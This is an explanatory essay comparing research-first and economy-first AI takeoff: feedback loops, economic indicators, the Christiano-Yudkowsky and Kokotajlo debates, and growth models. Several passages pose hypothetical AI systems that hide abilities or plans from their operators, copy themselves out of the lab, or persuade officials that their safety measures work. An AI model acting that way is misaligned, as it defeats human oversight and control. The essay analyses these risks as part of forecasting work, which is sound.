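# Research-first and economy-first AI takeoff: what each would look like to observers

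## The two orderings and the signs that would distinguish them

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities, or AI's effects on the world, begin to grow much faster than before. Researchers, most famously Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have argued for years about whether to expect one and how abrupt it would be. A related question is what would speed up first. In a research-first takeoff, AI speeds up AI research inside a few laboratories, and capabilities surge before the wider economy changes much. In an economy-first takeoff, AI spreads through ordinary work, raising output and changing wages, and the revenue pays for more computing power. The surge in capabilities comes afterwards.

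The definition covers both capabilities and effects because they can advance at different speeds. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) treats them as separate takeoffs. A capabilities takeoff is the period when AI systems collectively approach and pass human intelligence. An impact takeoff is the period when AI's effect on the world grows from significant to transformative, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Regulation and safety worries could keep very capable systems out of the economy for decades, making the impact takeoff slow even if the capabilities takeoff is fast. Firms could also adopt better systems more quickly than they adopted worse ones, which would make the impact takeoff fast.

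Much of the writing on this subject uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which has no agreed meaning. Two economists surveyed its uses in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for systems that improve with no human help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind that note, focuses instead on self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers. Full automation of AI research would not guarantee such acceleration, because progress can slow even as the machine workforce grows if each new idea is harder to find than the last.

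### How each loop works

A research-first takeoff depends on the software loop, in which better AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI, while the stock of chips stays fixed. The loop starts when a company trains a model good enough to take over part of AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. The company runs many copies of that model on chips it already owns, and the copies write code, run experiments and look for ways to train or run models with less computation. When they find some, the same chips can train a more capable model or run more copies of the existing one. The improved model or additional copies then join the research, and the cycle repeats.

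The research loop could be fast because it doesn't depend on outside customers or on anything being built. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can put an improved system back into its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours says in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that whether the loop speeds up or fizzles depends on whether algorithms at least double in quality when research effort on them doubles and the number of chips stays constant. If they do, each doubling of the automated workforce enables the next. Several things work against this: good ideas run out, experiments need chips, training needs data, some research tasks may resist automation, and long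 training runs take time.

An economy-first takeoff depends on the investment loop, in which earnings from AI buy the chips and data that make better AI, which then earns more. A company sells a system that can do some paid work, and customers rearrange their work around it and spend more on it. The company, or investors who expect that spending to grow, pay for more chips, which the company uses to train a more capable model and to run more copies of it for sale. Doubling the chips doubles the number of AI workers and also makes them better, so revenue can more than double. 80,000 Hours thinks the investment loop has better evidence behind it than the software loop, roughly for this reason.

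Each cycle of the investment loop depends on customers, construction sites and chip factories. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* gives the software loop the shortest time lags and chip production the longest, because it requires building new factories. According to 80,000 Hours, people who put most weight on algorithms tend to imagine a surge lasting 3 to 12 months, while those who put most weight on chips and robots imagine a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years.

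How little the economy could change during a research-first takeoff depends on which abilities are improving. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce value across the economy. The software loop requires only narrow capabilities. A system could become superb at making training code run faster but remain mediocre at settling insurance claims, so algorithmic progress would accelerate without a similar acceleration in economic output. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction would be less clear in practice. Progress in narrow capabilities would probably extend to mathematics and programming generally, since a computer can check the answers there, and it might later spread to messier work.

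### Who would notice first

An outside observer could use published statistics to watch for an economy-first takeoff. If machines were taking over work across the economy and producing more, three measures should rise: gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the goods and services a country produces in a year; growth in total factor productivity, the output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain; and the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows all three for this reason, along with nine other indicators.

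Ordinary people would also notice an economy-first takeoff, and governments would at least know that something was happening. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* is probably the plainest statement of the economy-first view. It predicts a "diffuse and salient" takeoff, in which several disruptive waves of automation displace workers and change public opinion about AI before anything like explosive growth begins.

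In a research-first takeoff, the early evidence is inside a few companies, which use their newest systems internally before selling them. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation of research could happen without outsiders seeing it. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, would give some warning, but they measure what a system can do, not how much faster its developers now work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges this and says the question needs direct evidence from within AI companies. Anthropic is one of those companies and largely controls the evidence it is describing.

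GDP is a particularly poor warning sign in this case. Davidson measures an impact takeoff by how long annual world GDP growth takes to rise from 5 to 20 per cent, compared with a recent rate of about 3 per cent, but he warns that such economic signs may appear long after dangerous capabilities do. He estimates that going from 100 billion human-level AI systems to a trillion might increase GDP by much less than a factor of two, because output also depends on physical inputs that thinking can't replace, such as the bricks in a house. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo goes further in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, arguing that AI systems might take over before GDP accelerates at all. Even if that is unlikely, GDP may still accelerate too late to serve as a warning.

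### The expected signs

Flat economic output alongside fast-improving benchmarks could be an early sign of a research-first takeoff. It could also be a sign of slow diffusion, in which capabilities improve but firms take years to turn them into output, with no takeoff under way. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes between models improving faster and society changing faster. Change in society depends mostly on deployment, adoption and other bottlenecks, and the essay's author suspects that better models will remove fewer of these than people assume.

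Most of the entries below follow from how the loops work. Epoch AI predicts the waves of job losses, and 80,000 Hours expects an early boom in wages for work that AI cannot yet do. The interest-rate row is based on two arguments from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab: people who expect to be much richer will save only if they earn more interest, and more productive capital can earn a higher return.

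| Sign | Research-first takeoff | Economy-first takeoff | Slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability growth | Speeds up sharply, perhaps first in coding and mathematics, and outruns growth in chips | Roughly keeps pace with growth in chips; the surge follows the rise in output | Steady or slowing, even if fast by ordinary standards |
| Internal use of AI in research | Rises early, and research itself gets much faster | Rises alongside use in other office work; people remain the limit on research | May rise a lot, with little effect on the pace of research |
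| Use of computing power | Shifts towards experiments and AI researchers; the total need not jump | Total climbs steeply, with a large share serving customers | Grows while investors are patient; customers' demand lags behind capacity |
| AI revenue | May lag behind capabilities, since the best systems work in-house | Rises steeply across many industries and pays for new chips | Rises more slowly than capabilities would suggest |
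| Output growth | Near normal until after the surge | Rises before the surge, along with total factor productivity | Near normal for years, then perhaps a slow improvement |
| Wages and jobs | Little change outside software and AI until late | Visible waves of job losses, higher pay for work AI cannot do, a rising capital share | Gradual change, occupation by occupation |
| Real interest rates | Near normal if investors miss what is happening; a jump if they see it | Rise as returns on capital and expected incomes rise | Near normal, apart from any effect of heavy borrowing for data centres |

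The research-first and slow-diffusion columns are the same, or nearly the same, for output and for wages and jobs, the rows that official statisticians cover best. They differ most on whether research is getting faster, which an observer needs the companies' own records to judge. Interest rates depend on what investors believe, so a research-first takeoff that nobody outside the companies had noticed would not affect them.

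### Mixed cases

The two loops can run together, and some overlap is likely, because a better algorithm makes a better product, and revenue from the product buys chips for testing the next algorithm. Forethought notes that even a software loop too weak to accelerate by itself could contribute to an acceleration that also draws on AI-designed chips. The loops could also run in sequence. 80,000 Hours finds it quite likely that AI will stay too uneven to work on its own but earn enough to sustain investment, until researchers remove the last obstacles at some point in the 2030s and the software loop starts. An observer would then see the economy-first signs for some years before the research-first ones. The world would have had more time to prepare, but it would also have built far more robots and data centres for the surge to use.

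An investment loop confined to a few firms is harder to classify. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, "output" can stand for a country's GDP or for the revenue of a single AI company. A company that earns more can buy more chips, train better models and earn more again, which they think could accelerate capabilities without much effect on the wider economy. If a firm's revenue rises from $10 billion to $100 billion in an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, the extra $90 billion equals 0.3 per cent of output, which can be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the national accounts.

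The loop can also run for a while before the revenue exists, because AI companies have paid for most of their spending with outside investment, which depends on what investors expect to earn. During such a period, national statistics would resemble the research-first column, and the companies' accounts would resemble the economy-first one. The best way to tell the difference is probably to compare capability growth with growth in chips. If models improve about as fast as the new chips would predict, spending is driving the progress, and if they improve much faster, better algorithms are. This comparison gives little evidence about whether AI or people found the algorithms, so it cannot by itself establish that a software loop is running.

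### What a sign is worth

An indicator is useful only to the extent that its probability differs between the competing explanations. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under another. If the ratio is 1, the observation, however striking, should not change anyone's mind about which explanation is right.

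To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks research-first takeoff, economy-first takeoff and slow diffusion are equally likely, and output then grows at its normal rate for a year. Such a year had a 90 per cent chance under research-first takeoff or slow diffusion, but a 30 per cent chance under economy-first takeoff. The observer multiplies each starting probability by the chance of such a year and rescales the results to total 100 per cent, which gives economy-first takeoff about 14 per cent and each of the others about 43 per cent. Economy-first takeoff now looks less likely because normal growth was three times as likely under either alternative. The year doesn't help the observer distinguish research-first takeoff from slow diffusion, because normal growth was equally likely under both.

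Suppose independent auditors then visit the laboratories and find that research has sped up sharply with no additional chips. If that finding had a 60 per cent chance under research-first takeoff and 10 per cent under each of the others, the observer's belief in research-first takeoff rises from 43 to about 82 per cent. The audit helps the observer choose between the two explanations, which another decade of flat GDP figures could not do if those figures were equally likely under both.

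The Stanford Digital Economy Lab similarly warns that its indicators are consistent with an AI-driven takeoff but do not prove one. It discarded one candidate indicator, the ratio of capital to output, because it was unclear which way a takeoff would move it. The ratio could rise at first, if firms add machines before automation raises output much, and fall later, if each machine produces far more.

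Likelihood ratios can be multiplied together only when the signs are independent under each explanation, and many of these signs are not. A single improved model can raise benchmark scores, fill data centres and prompt an excited company announcement in the same month, and an observer who counts these as three pieces of evidence will become too confident. The ratios also depend on what companies choose to publish. Chan and colleagues describe the companies' voluntary reporting on research automation as incomplete and uneven. If a company releases figures only when they flatter it, an impressive figure is fairly likely under all three explanations, so its likelihood ratio is closer to 1 than it first appears.

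## What the arguments predict

The usual test for telling a gradual takeoff from an abrupt one comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In a 2018 essay, he predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. He also predicted an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Christiano called this a slow takeoff, although doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the recent rate.

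Christiano's reason was that people can usually build a worse version of something before a good one, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would be worth almost as much. Before anyone builds AI that can double output in a year, someone should have built AI that can raise it by, say, 50 per cent, and he thought the gap between the two would probably last years. Weaker systems would therefore have transformed the world before the strongest ones arrived, much as in an economy-first takeoff. He thought such reasoning had a very good record for past technologies, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

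The best counter-argument Christiano knew of was that humans differ only a little from chimpanzees in biology but enormously in practical power. If the last AI before human level is like a chimpanzee, it will be nearly useless, and human-level AI will affect the economy without warning. Christiano found the analogy weak. Evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to do science, so that ability could jump while the traits under selection changed smoothly. AI developers are trying to make useful systems, so he expected usefulness to rise more steadily.

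### A worked example

Michael Dickens argued in *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* that if AI starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows much faster than the rest, GDP growth will hardly change until AI is about to overtake everything else. Growth figures could therefore jump even if the technology developed gradually.

Christiano answered with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so world output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 1, while AI output starts at *a* and grows *k*-fold each year. World output is 1 + *a* this year and 1 + *ka* next year. A one-year doubling begins when 1 + *ka* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*k* − 2). World output is then 1 + 1/(*k* − 2), or (*k* − 1)/(*k* − 2).

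Christiano used threefold growth, but the algebra works for any growth factor *k* above two. If *k* is 3, the one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output and the world economy is twice its human-only size. If *k* is 10, the doubling begins when AI output is an eighth of human output and the economy is 1.125 times its human-only size. The table shows world output in the years around the start of the doubling.

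| Yearly growth of AI output | 4 years before | 3 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before | One-year doubling begins | 1 year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.32 | 1.80 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3-fold | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 10-fold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 2.25 |

At threefold growth the result is nearly a tie. Output rises from 1.01 to 2 over the four years, slightly less than a doubling, and a little growth in human output makes up the difference. If human output grows by 3 per cent a year, the four-year doubling comes first as long as AI output grows less than about 3.2-fold a year. So Christiano's prediction holds in this model only if *k* is about 3 or less.

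Tenfold annual growth fails the test by a wide margin. AI adds about 1 per cent to world output in one year, 11 per cent in the next and 100 per cent in the year after. A statistician who waited for a clear break in the GDP series would have perhaps a year's notice, less the publication delay.

The arithmetic doesn't depend on why AI output grows. If the investment loop alone drove tenfold growth, through revenue and new chips, the world would still fail Christiano's test. The test measures how abruptly output rises, so failing it would not show that AI research had sped up first.

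When he replied to Dickens, Christiano believed that AI's economic output was already more than tripling each year, which in the simple model points to a fast takeoff. He expected the actual takeoff to be slower. People and AI systems produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, so AI can raise output well before it replaces anyone. He gave perhaps a 30 per cent chance that one source of this complementarity, the difference in how long a task each can handle, would be enough to make the takeoff clearly slow. Research also needs chips and experiments, so doubling the labour doesn't double the results. Some of the growth also came from rapid increases in investment, which become harder to sustain once companies are spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

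Another participant thought complementarity was too low to matter in practice. The argument that it does matter relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that the part of a job nobody speeds up limits the speed of the whole. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old pace, the job can go at most ten times faster, however fast the machines are. The biggest gains would then arrive only when people leave the process altogether. The same participant said that giving up the belief that complementarity is low would, alone, make a slow takeoff look likely.

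Christiano also listed forces pushing towards a faster takeoff, one of which resembles the software loop. Few people work on AI research, but a large share of AI systems might. If half of all AI labour went into AI research, progress could speed up significantly once AI output matched that of millions of people, instead of billions. World output would barely have changed by then. He concluded that some measures of output would probably show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending on how much value they give to AI research. On the four-year test, he had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, though almost all of that was for worlds close to the boundary.

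### Yudkowsky's abrupt ending

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went through Christiano's essay line by line with its author in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, with no year of 3,000 per cent growth beforehand. He argued that world GDP tends to return to its trend after a shock, but that an AI able to build its own molecular machinery could leave that trend with nothing to pull it back.

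Yudkowsky accepted that worse versions come first but denied that they have nearly as much effect. The first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it became critical, but at that point it produced no useful power. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, contained little new technology compared with what it inherited, but it broke the trend in playing strength. In his view, a system could contain 19 of the 20 necessary insights and have far less than 95 per cent of the impact.

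He also thought the outside world had thresholds. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would save almost no time while approval still took months. Self-driving cars would not raise output until officials allowed them on the road. An AI that could hide most of a plan from its operators would have reason to do nothing, but it might act once it could hide all of it. Small improvements in ability could therefore have no visible effect for a long time and then a very large one.

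Yudkowsky's third argument was about self-improvement, and his example resembles a research-first takeoff. In it, a laboratory uses an AI internally on a dozen experiments. The next version is good at rebuilding AI systems, and the staff give it ten times the computing power while they debate whether to tell anyone outside. It becomes general, realises that it should hide its abilities, and copies itself elsewhere to continue the work. Yudkowsky stressed that this was one of many possible routes. He wanted an example in which an earlier system had most of the code but little of the impact.

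Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from chimpanzees than Christiano did. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but the same brains could also do nuclear engineering. Since evolution achieved this by adding fairly few genes, he argued, some small change in design must produce a very wide range of abilities. A four-year doubling of world output would require weaker AI to get past regulators and spread through the economy, followed by four years of growth in which nobody found that more general design.

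Yudkowsky's argument from regulation predicts flat GDP whether or not capabilities jump, so it supports the slow-diffusion view as much as his own. He expects an abrupt jump because he believes a compact design can generalise very widely, and his main evidence for that is a single episode, the evolution of humans. Christiano can point to many technologies that improved gradually, but none of them could do the research needed to improve itself. Neither man had a record of cases closely resembling AI takeoff.

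### Revenue before takeoff

World output is a poor way to settle this dispute in advance, because on both views AI has a large effect on it only fairly late. In 2023 Christiano suggested watching AI revenue instead. On the slow view, general AI systems should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view they should earn less, though how much less was hard to say. Christiano put the range at $10 million to $10 trillion. The low end corresponds to ten people in a basement, and the high end is just short of the slow view. He spread the fast view's probability evenly across the six tenfold steps in that range.

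Christiano guessed that large, general deep-learning systems would bring in about $1 billion that year. Going from $10 million to $1 billion covers two of the six tenfold steps, so a third of the fast-takeoff worlds should already have taken off. Revenue had a two-thirds chance of reaching $1 billion before takeoff under the fast view and was almost certain to do so under the slow one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3/2 in favour of slow takeoff. The ratio would be 3 at $100 billion and 6 at $1 trillion. An observer who began with even odds would put the probability of slow takeoff at 60 per cent at $1 billion, 75 per cent at $100 billion and about 86 per cent at $1 trillion. AI revenue has since grown to around $100 billion a year, so from even odds Christiano's method now gives slow takeoff a probability of roughly 75 per cent.

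One critic rejected the even spread. He said that a belief in fast takeoff is no help in predicting how much money ordinary AI software will make, just as the conservation of energy is no help in predicting the half-life of tritium, and that this ignorance doesn't justify predicting that every sum is equally likely. Christiano replied that if weaker systems transform the economy first, the takeoff is slow by definition, so anyone who expects a fast one must expect the revenue of those systems to stop growing at some point. Anyone who thinks all the evidence might arrive between $1 trillion and $10 trillion should explain why AI could earn the smaller sum but not the larger.

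The critic also made a stronger point, that $1 billion in revenue was a safe prediction on anybody's view, so reaching it should have changed few minds. Translation alone is an industry of about $60 billion a year, and people had known for decades that software could do the low-priced work. Christiano disagreed. He did not think anyone could have been sure beforehand that a system trained to imitate human text would be able to hold customer-support conversations or write code well enough to help a software engineer.

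Another participant defended Yudkowsky by distinguishing work that requires a truly general mind from work that weaker systems can learn to do. On this view, revenue shows how much of the second kind of work there is to sell, and only an AI system doing something the theory said it couldn't do would undermine the distinction. Christiano said he had seen only vague accounts of the distinction and wanted a description of the tasks that current methods would never be able to do.

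These ratios are modest even at face value. Someone who initially thought fast takeoff ten times as likely as slow takeoff would still think it more than three times as likely if revenue reached $100 billion. Christiano thought a factor of two was about as much evidence as people normally get in a messy dispute. He said believers could not keep ignoring such factors, because ten of them reduce 99.9 per cent confidence to even odds. He also accepted that revenue can count against a fast takeoff but cannot support one until the takeoff happens.

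Capabilities that advance faster than revenue may be evidence on the other side. Christiano and Yudkowsky had a bet on how soon AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Christiano said in 2021 that losing it might move him from a 30 to a 50 per cent chance of a hard takeoff. AI reached the standard in time for Yudkowsky to win. That shift implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which cancels most of the factor of 3 from revenue of $100 billion. The two numbers are too rough to offset against each other with any confidence, and they may refer to slightly different events. Still, an observer following Christiano's method would update on both the revenue and the mathematics result.

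Later commentators are divided in the same way. Some think the world looks more like Yudkowsky's picture than Christiano's, because anyone can buy access to very capable models at modest prices and the wider economy has changed little. Others reply that revenue has been growing at least threefold a year and will probably reach $1 trillion before AI is capable of a takeover. That would be less than the $10 trillion or more that Christiano seems to have expected, but probably much more than Yudkowsky expected. It would also fall between two cases Christiano described in his answer to Dickens. He thought revenue in the tens of trillions would make slow takeoff very likely, and that if revenue reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend on how much value investors put on AI's future.

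### Growth as a late signal

Kokotajlo thinks GDP is the wrong thing to watch even if Christiano is right about it. He is interested in the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advancing AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but each requires certain AI abilities and follows them after some delay. He sees no reason to expect either the abilities or the delays to match. Either event could come years before the other, though he thinks there is a good chance the point of no return comes first.

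One reason is that new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run could be worth having as the secret strategist of a political faction, but it couldn't replace office workers at that price. Another is that speeding up the world economy may take years, because companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. But an AI that wanted to get rid of opposition to its plans might only have to persuade powerful people that its safety measures worked, and some respected humans would probably be telling them so already.

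Some of Kokotajlo's other scenarios don't need an AI with plans of its own. Rival powers could hoard their best systems, so that advanced research never reaches the market. AI persuasion tools could damage public debate until governments can no longer deal with the problem. He also describes a "sonic boom" in research tools, in which progress is so fast that dangerous inventions appear before earlier, merely profitable ones have raised economic growth. This last scenario links his argument most directly to a research-first takeoff. The others could happen under any ordering.

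Kokotajlo cites European conquest as a precedent. By 1700 Europeans directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans from forts and ports along the coasts of Africa and Asia. World output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Kokotajlo thinks that by 1700 the conquered peoples could do little to change who would dominate the world. He also notes that Hernán Cortés took only two years to conquer Mexico, less time than a better product may need to take over its market.

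In the forum discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, critics questioned whether growth had been so ordinary, and one claimed that 0.14 per cent a year was already high by historical standards. Kokotajlo replied that this figure might be for population, whereas his was for output. He added that he had picked 1700 because it was the first date at which an observer could say that growth was taking off, and that the point of no return had already passed by then. He compared this to US output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven, with observers accepting only at the end of the seven years that something new might be happening.

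The example shows that control of much of the world can change hands without a clear signal in output. It can't show how often this happens, and Kokotajlo warns against relying on it. The conquest also differs from an AI takeover in ways that affect the timing, since it lasted two centuries and everyone involved could see it.

Christiano also remained unconvinced because he expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. Companies could then deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. If he is right, AI's economic effects will appear with less delay, and GDP will be a more useful warning sign.

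A simpler objection is that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to be catastrophic, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that raising the world's growth rate would mean automating an unusually large share of human work, perhaps 30 per cent of tasks. By the time AI can do that much, it may well be able to do one of the things that lead to a point of no return. He is more sympathetic to the suggestion that observers use the market value of leading AI projects, which he considers a much better proxy than GDP.

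He also describes two cases in which Christiano's test gives the wrong answer about the things that matter to him. In one, profitable AI is everywhere in the news and many companies have advanced systems, but deployment takes years. World growth then jumps from 3 to 300 per cent with no period of 30 per cent growth in between, even though people had plenty of warning. In the other, a government and a leading company pool their computing power and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It quickly outmanoeuvres its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy, so output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

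Kokotajlo would judge a takeoff by what the world is like just before the point of no return. He asks whether smaller AI failures have given people a chance to learn, whether the public and governments are alarmed, how many different systems and projects there are, and how strange ordinary events have become. An outsider can follow most of these without growth statistics, but they are harder to quantify.

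### Past doublings

Christiano's prediction would have less historical support if world output had often started doubling much faster than ever before without first doubling at an intermediate speed. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), with Kokotajlo as corresponding author, looked for such cases. The researchers used Wikipedia's estimates of gross world product, most of which come from the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, they calculated how long the latest doubling had taken, then checked whether an earlier doubling had taken at most four times as long.

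They found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, and it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no sign of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The data for that period are very sparse, so the researchers extrapolated from the growth rate just before it, at which a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years. The obvious explanation is the start of farming around 9000 BC.

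The Middle Ages were nearly a third exception. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that. The period technically does not count as an exception, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in AD 1200. Output fell between 1100 and 1300, and AI Impacts suspected that the growth after 1300 was different in kind from a takeoff.

By this count the Industrial Revolution was not an exception, and a takeoff that failed Christiano's test would be the first clear break of its kind in about 5,000 years. That gives his prediction some support, but not much, because there have been few doublings and historians' estimates of ancient output are partly guesswork. The page also has a note saying that the spreadsheet behind the count was "temporarily wrong", and the note was still there after the last recorded update. Anyone who compares AI to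 farming rather than to the steam engine can also cite the exceptions as a precedent for a fast takeoff. Christiano has acknowledged this, describing the threshold as probably similar to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times.

### Broad automation or research first

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mostly about how sudden the change would be. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, address the order of events directly, arguing that AI will take over ordinary work before it can fully take over research, and that ordinary work is worth more.

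The argument for the second claim starts with growth accounting, which divides past growth among its causes. US labour productivity, or output per hour, grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only about 0.2 percentage points of that to R&D that private firms paid for. Public R&D costs less in total, but its benefits spread further. Economists Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated in 2023 that it accounts for a quarter of growth in total factor productivity, which was 0.8 per cent a year, so it adds another 0.2 points. Private and public R&D together therefore account for 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about 20 per cent. Roughly half of productivity growth came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest came from other sources, such as better management and learning on the job.

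Erdil and Barnett check this against spending. The United States spends about $5 trillion a year on capital investment and $1 trillion on private R&D, the same five-to-one ratio as the estimated contributions of capital and R&D to growth. They then compare elasticities, the percentage change in output from a 1 per cent change in each input. The elasticity for labour is about 0.6, which they think is probably around five times that for R&D. Even if R&D caused all growth in total factor productivity, its elasticity would be about 0.3, half that of labour. Firms also keep only part of the benefit of their own research. A company with a capable AI system should therefore earn more by selling it for everyday work than by using it for research.

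This argument is good on where the money is but weaker on what will speed up first. Most of the R&D in those statistics has nothing to do with AI, and a research-first takeoff needs only AI research to accelerate, however small a part of the economy that is. Estimates from decades in which the research workforce grew slowly may also be a poor guide to a workforce that multiplies within a year. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI systems are as good as experts and cost about as much to run as today's, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies employ now.

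In a separate reply to the software loop, Erdil and Barnett think research needs experiments as well as ideas, so a shortage of chips would probably stop the loop early. Formal growth models treat this question more carefully. Erdil and Barnett add that programmers have been automating parts of research for decades, first with software libraries and then with AI coding tools, without science accelerating dramatically. A critic answered that the coding tools had only recently become really good and companies had not had time to reorganise around them. The software libraries are older, so they are better evidence for Erdil and Barnett's view, but they have only ever done a small part of a researcher's job.

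Erdil and Barnett's case for the ordering depends on what researchers do at work. They took 14 tasks that a US government survey of occupations lists for medical scientists, and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. Medical scientists also handle toxic materials, prepare tissue samples and direct long studies with other people. Erdil and Barnett then used GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations and found a similar pattern. An AI that could do everything a researcher does would need to operate software, manage long projects, work with a team and often handle physical equipment. Such an AI, they argue, could do most other jobs too, and companies would already have used it or its predecessors to automate a large share of them.

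The medical scientist is an awkward example for AI research, because AI research involves no tissue samples. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI R&D may be one of the first kinds of work to be automated. Nearly all of it happens on computers, and many of its results are easy to measure, such as whether a change made training faster. A company that automates it gains a large advantage over competitors. AI companies also know this work better than any other because they do it themselves, and they have records of how their staff do it.

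Other replies give further reasons specific to AI research. These researchers earn very high salaries, so it can pay to replace them with a system that would be too expensive for an office. Failures also matter less in research, since a laboratory can discard 99 bad ideas and profit from the hundredth, while a hospital can't accept that failure rate in surgery. Regulators rarely require a human to write training code. According to one reply, governments can be expected to put research in AI, chips and weapons first, even if broad automation might contribute more to growth, because national power would come from that research.

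Despite these points, AI research still requires long-term planning and judgement, as other difficult work does. If those abilities arrive last, AI could write nearly all the code in a laboratory while people still chose the experiments, and research might get only somewhat faster. Erdil and Barnett's claim about a complete researcher and Chan and colleagues' claim about which tasks are automated first could then both be true. To tell the two orderings apart, an observer would need to know how much research speeds up while it is only partly automated. A large speed-up at that stage, with shops and offices working much as before, would be strong evidence against Erdil and Barnett's view.

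## What formal models predict

Economists have tried to work out how large a speed-up in research would have to be to sustain itself. Their models use a few elasticities to express the conditions under which the software loop and the investment loop would each accelerate, including whether either depends on the wider economy. The models are less useful for predicting the order of events, because in most of them the modeller sets that order by choosing how soon AI can do each kind of work, and the takeoff follows from that choice.

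### The software loop alone

The model of Cunningham and colleagues starts with algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given level. If developers can match last year's system with a third of the computing power, efficiency has tripled. Efficiency and training compute together determine AI capabilities. Human researchers and AI make the discoveries that raise efficiency, at a pace that also depends on how much people have already discovered. Fuller versions of the model add data, which helps train better systems, and the computing power used for experiments and for running the AI systems that do research.

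A gain in efficiency affects later discoveries directly, because earlier ideas can inspire new ones or use up the easy ones. It also affects them indirectly, by making AI more capable, since more capable AI finds more improvements. Cunningham and colleagues call this indirect path the core feedback loop, and they calculate its strength by multiplying the elasticities along it. If 1 per cent more efficiency raises capabilities by 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability raises the flow of discoveries by 0.4 per cent, the loop's strength is 0.2.

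Suppose the numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed. Efficiency then grows at an increasing rate if a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the flow of discoveries by more than 1 per cent, counting both effects. Let *s* be the direct effect, *c* the elasticity of capabilities to efficiency, and *r* the elasticity of discoveries to capabilities. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

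*s* + *rc* > 1

If the sum is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is less than 1, growth slows down. As long as *s* is below 1, the same condition can be written as

*rc* / (1 − *s*) > 1

The left-hand side is the strength of the core loop after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *s* has been well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research effort.

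As an invented example, suppose *s* and *c* are both 0.5 and *r* is 1.2. The core loop is then 1.2 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 1.2, and research accelerates. The condition does not include output, so a company could meet it without gaining new customers, provided it could afford to keep its existing chips running.

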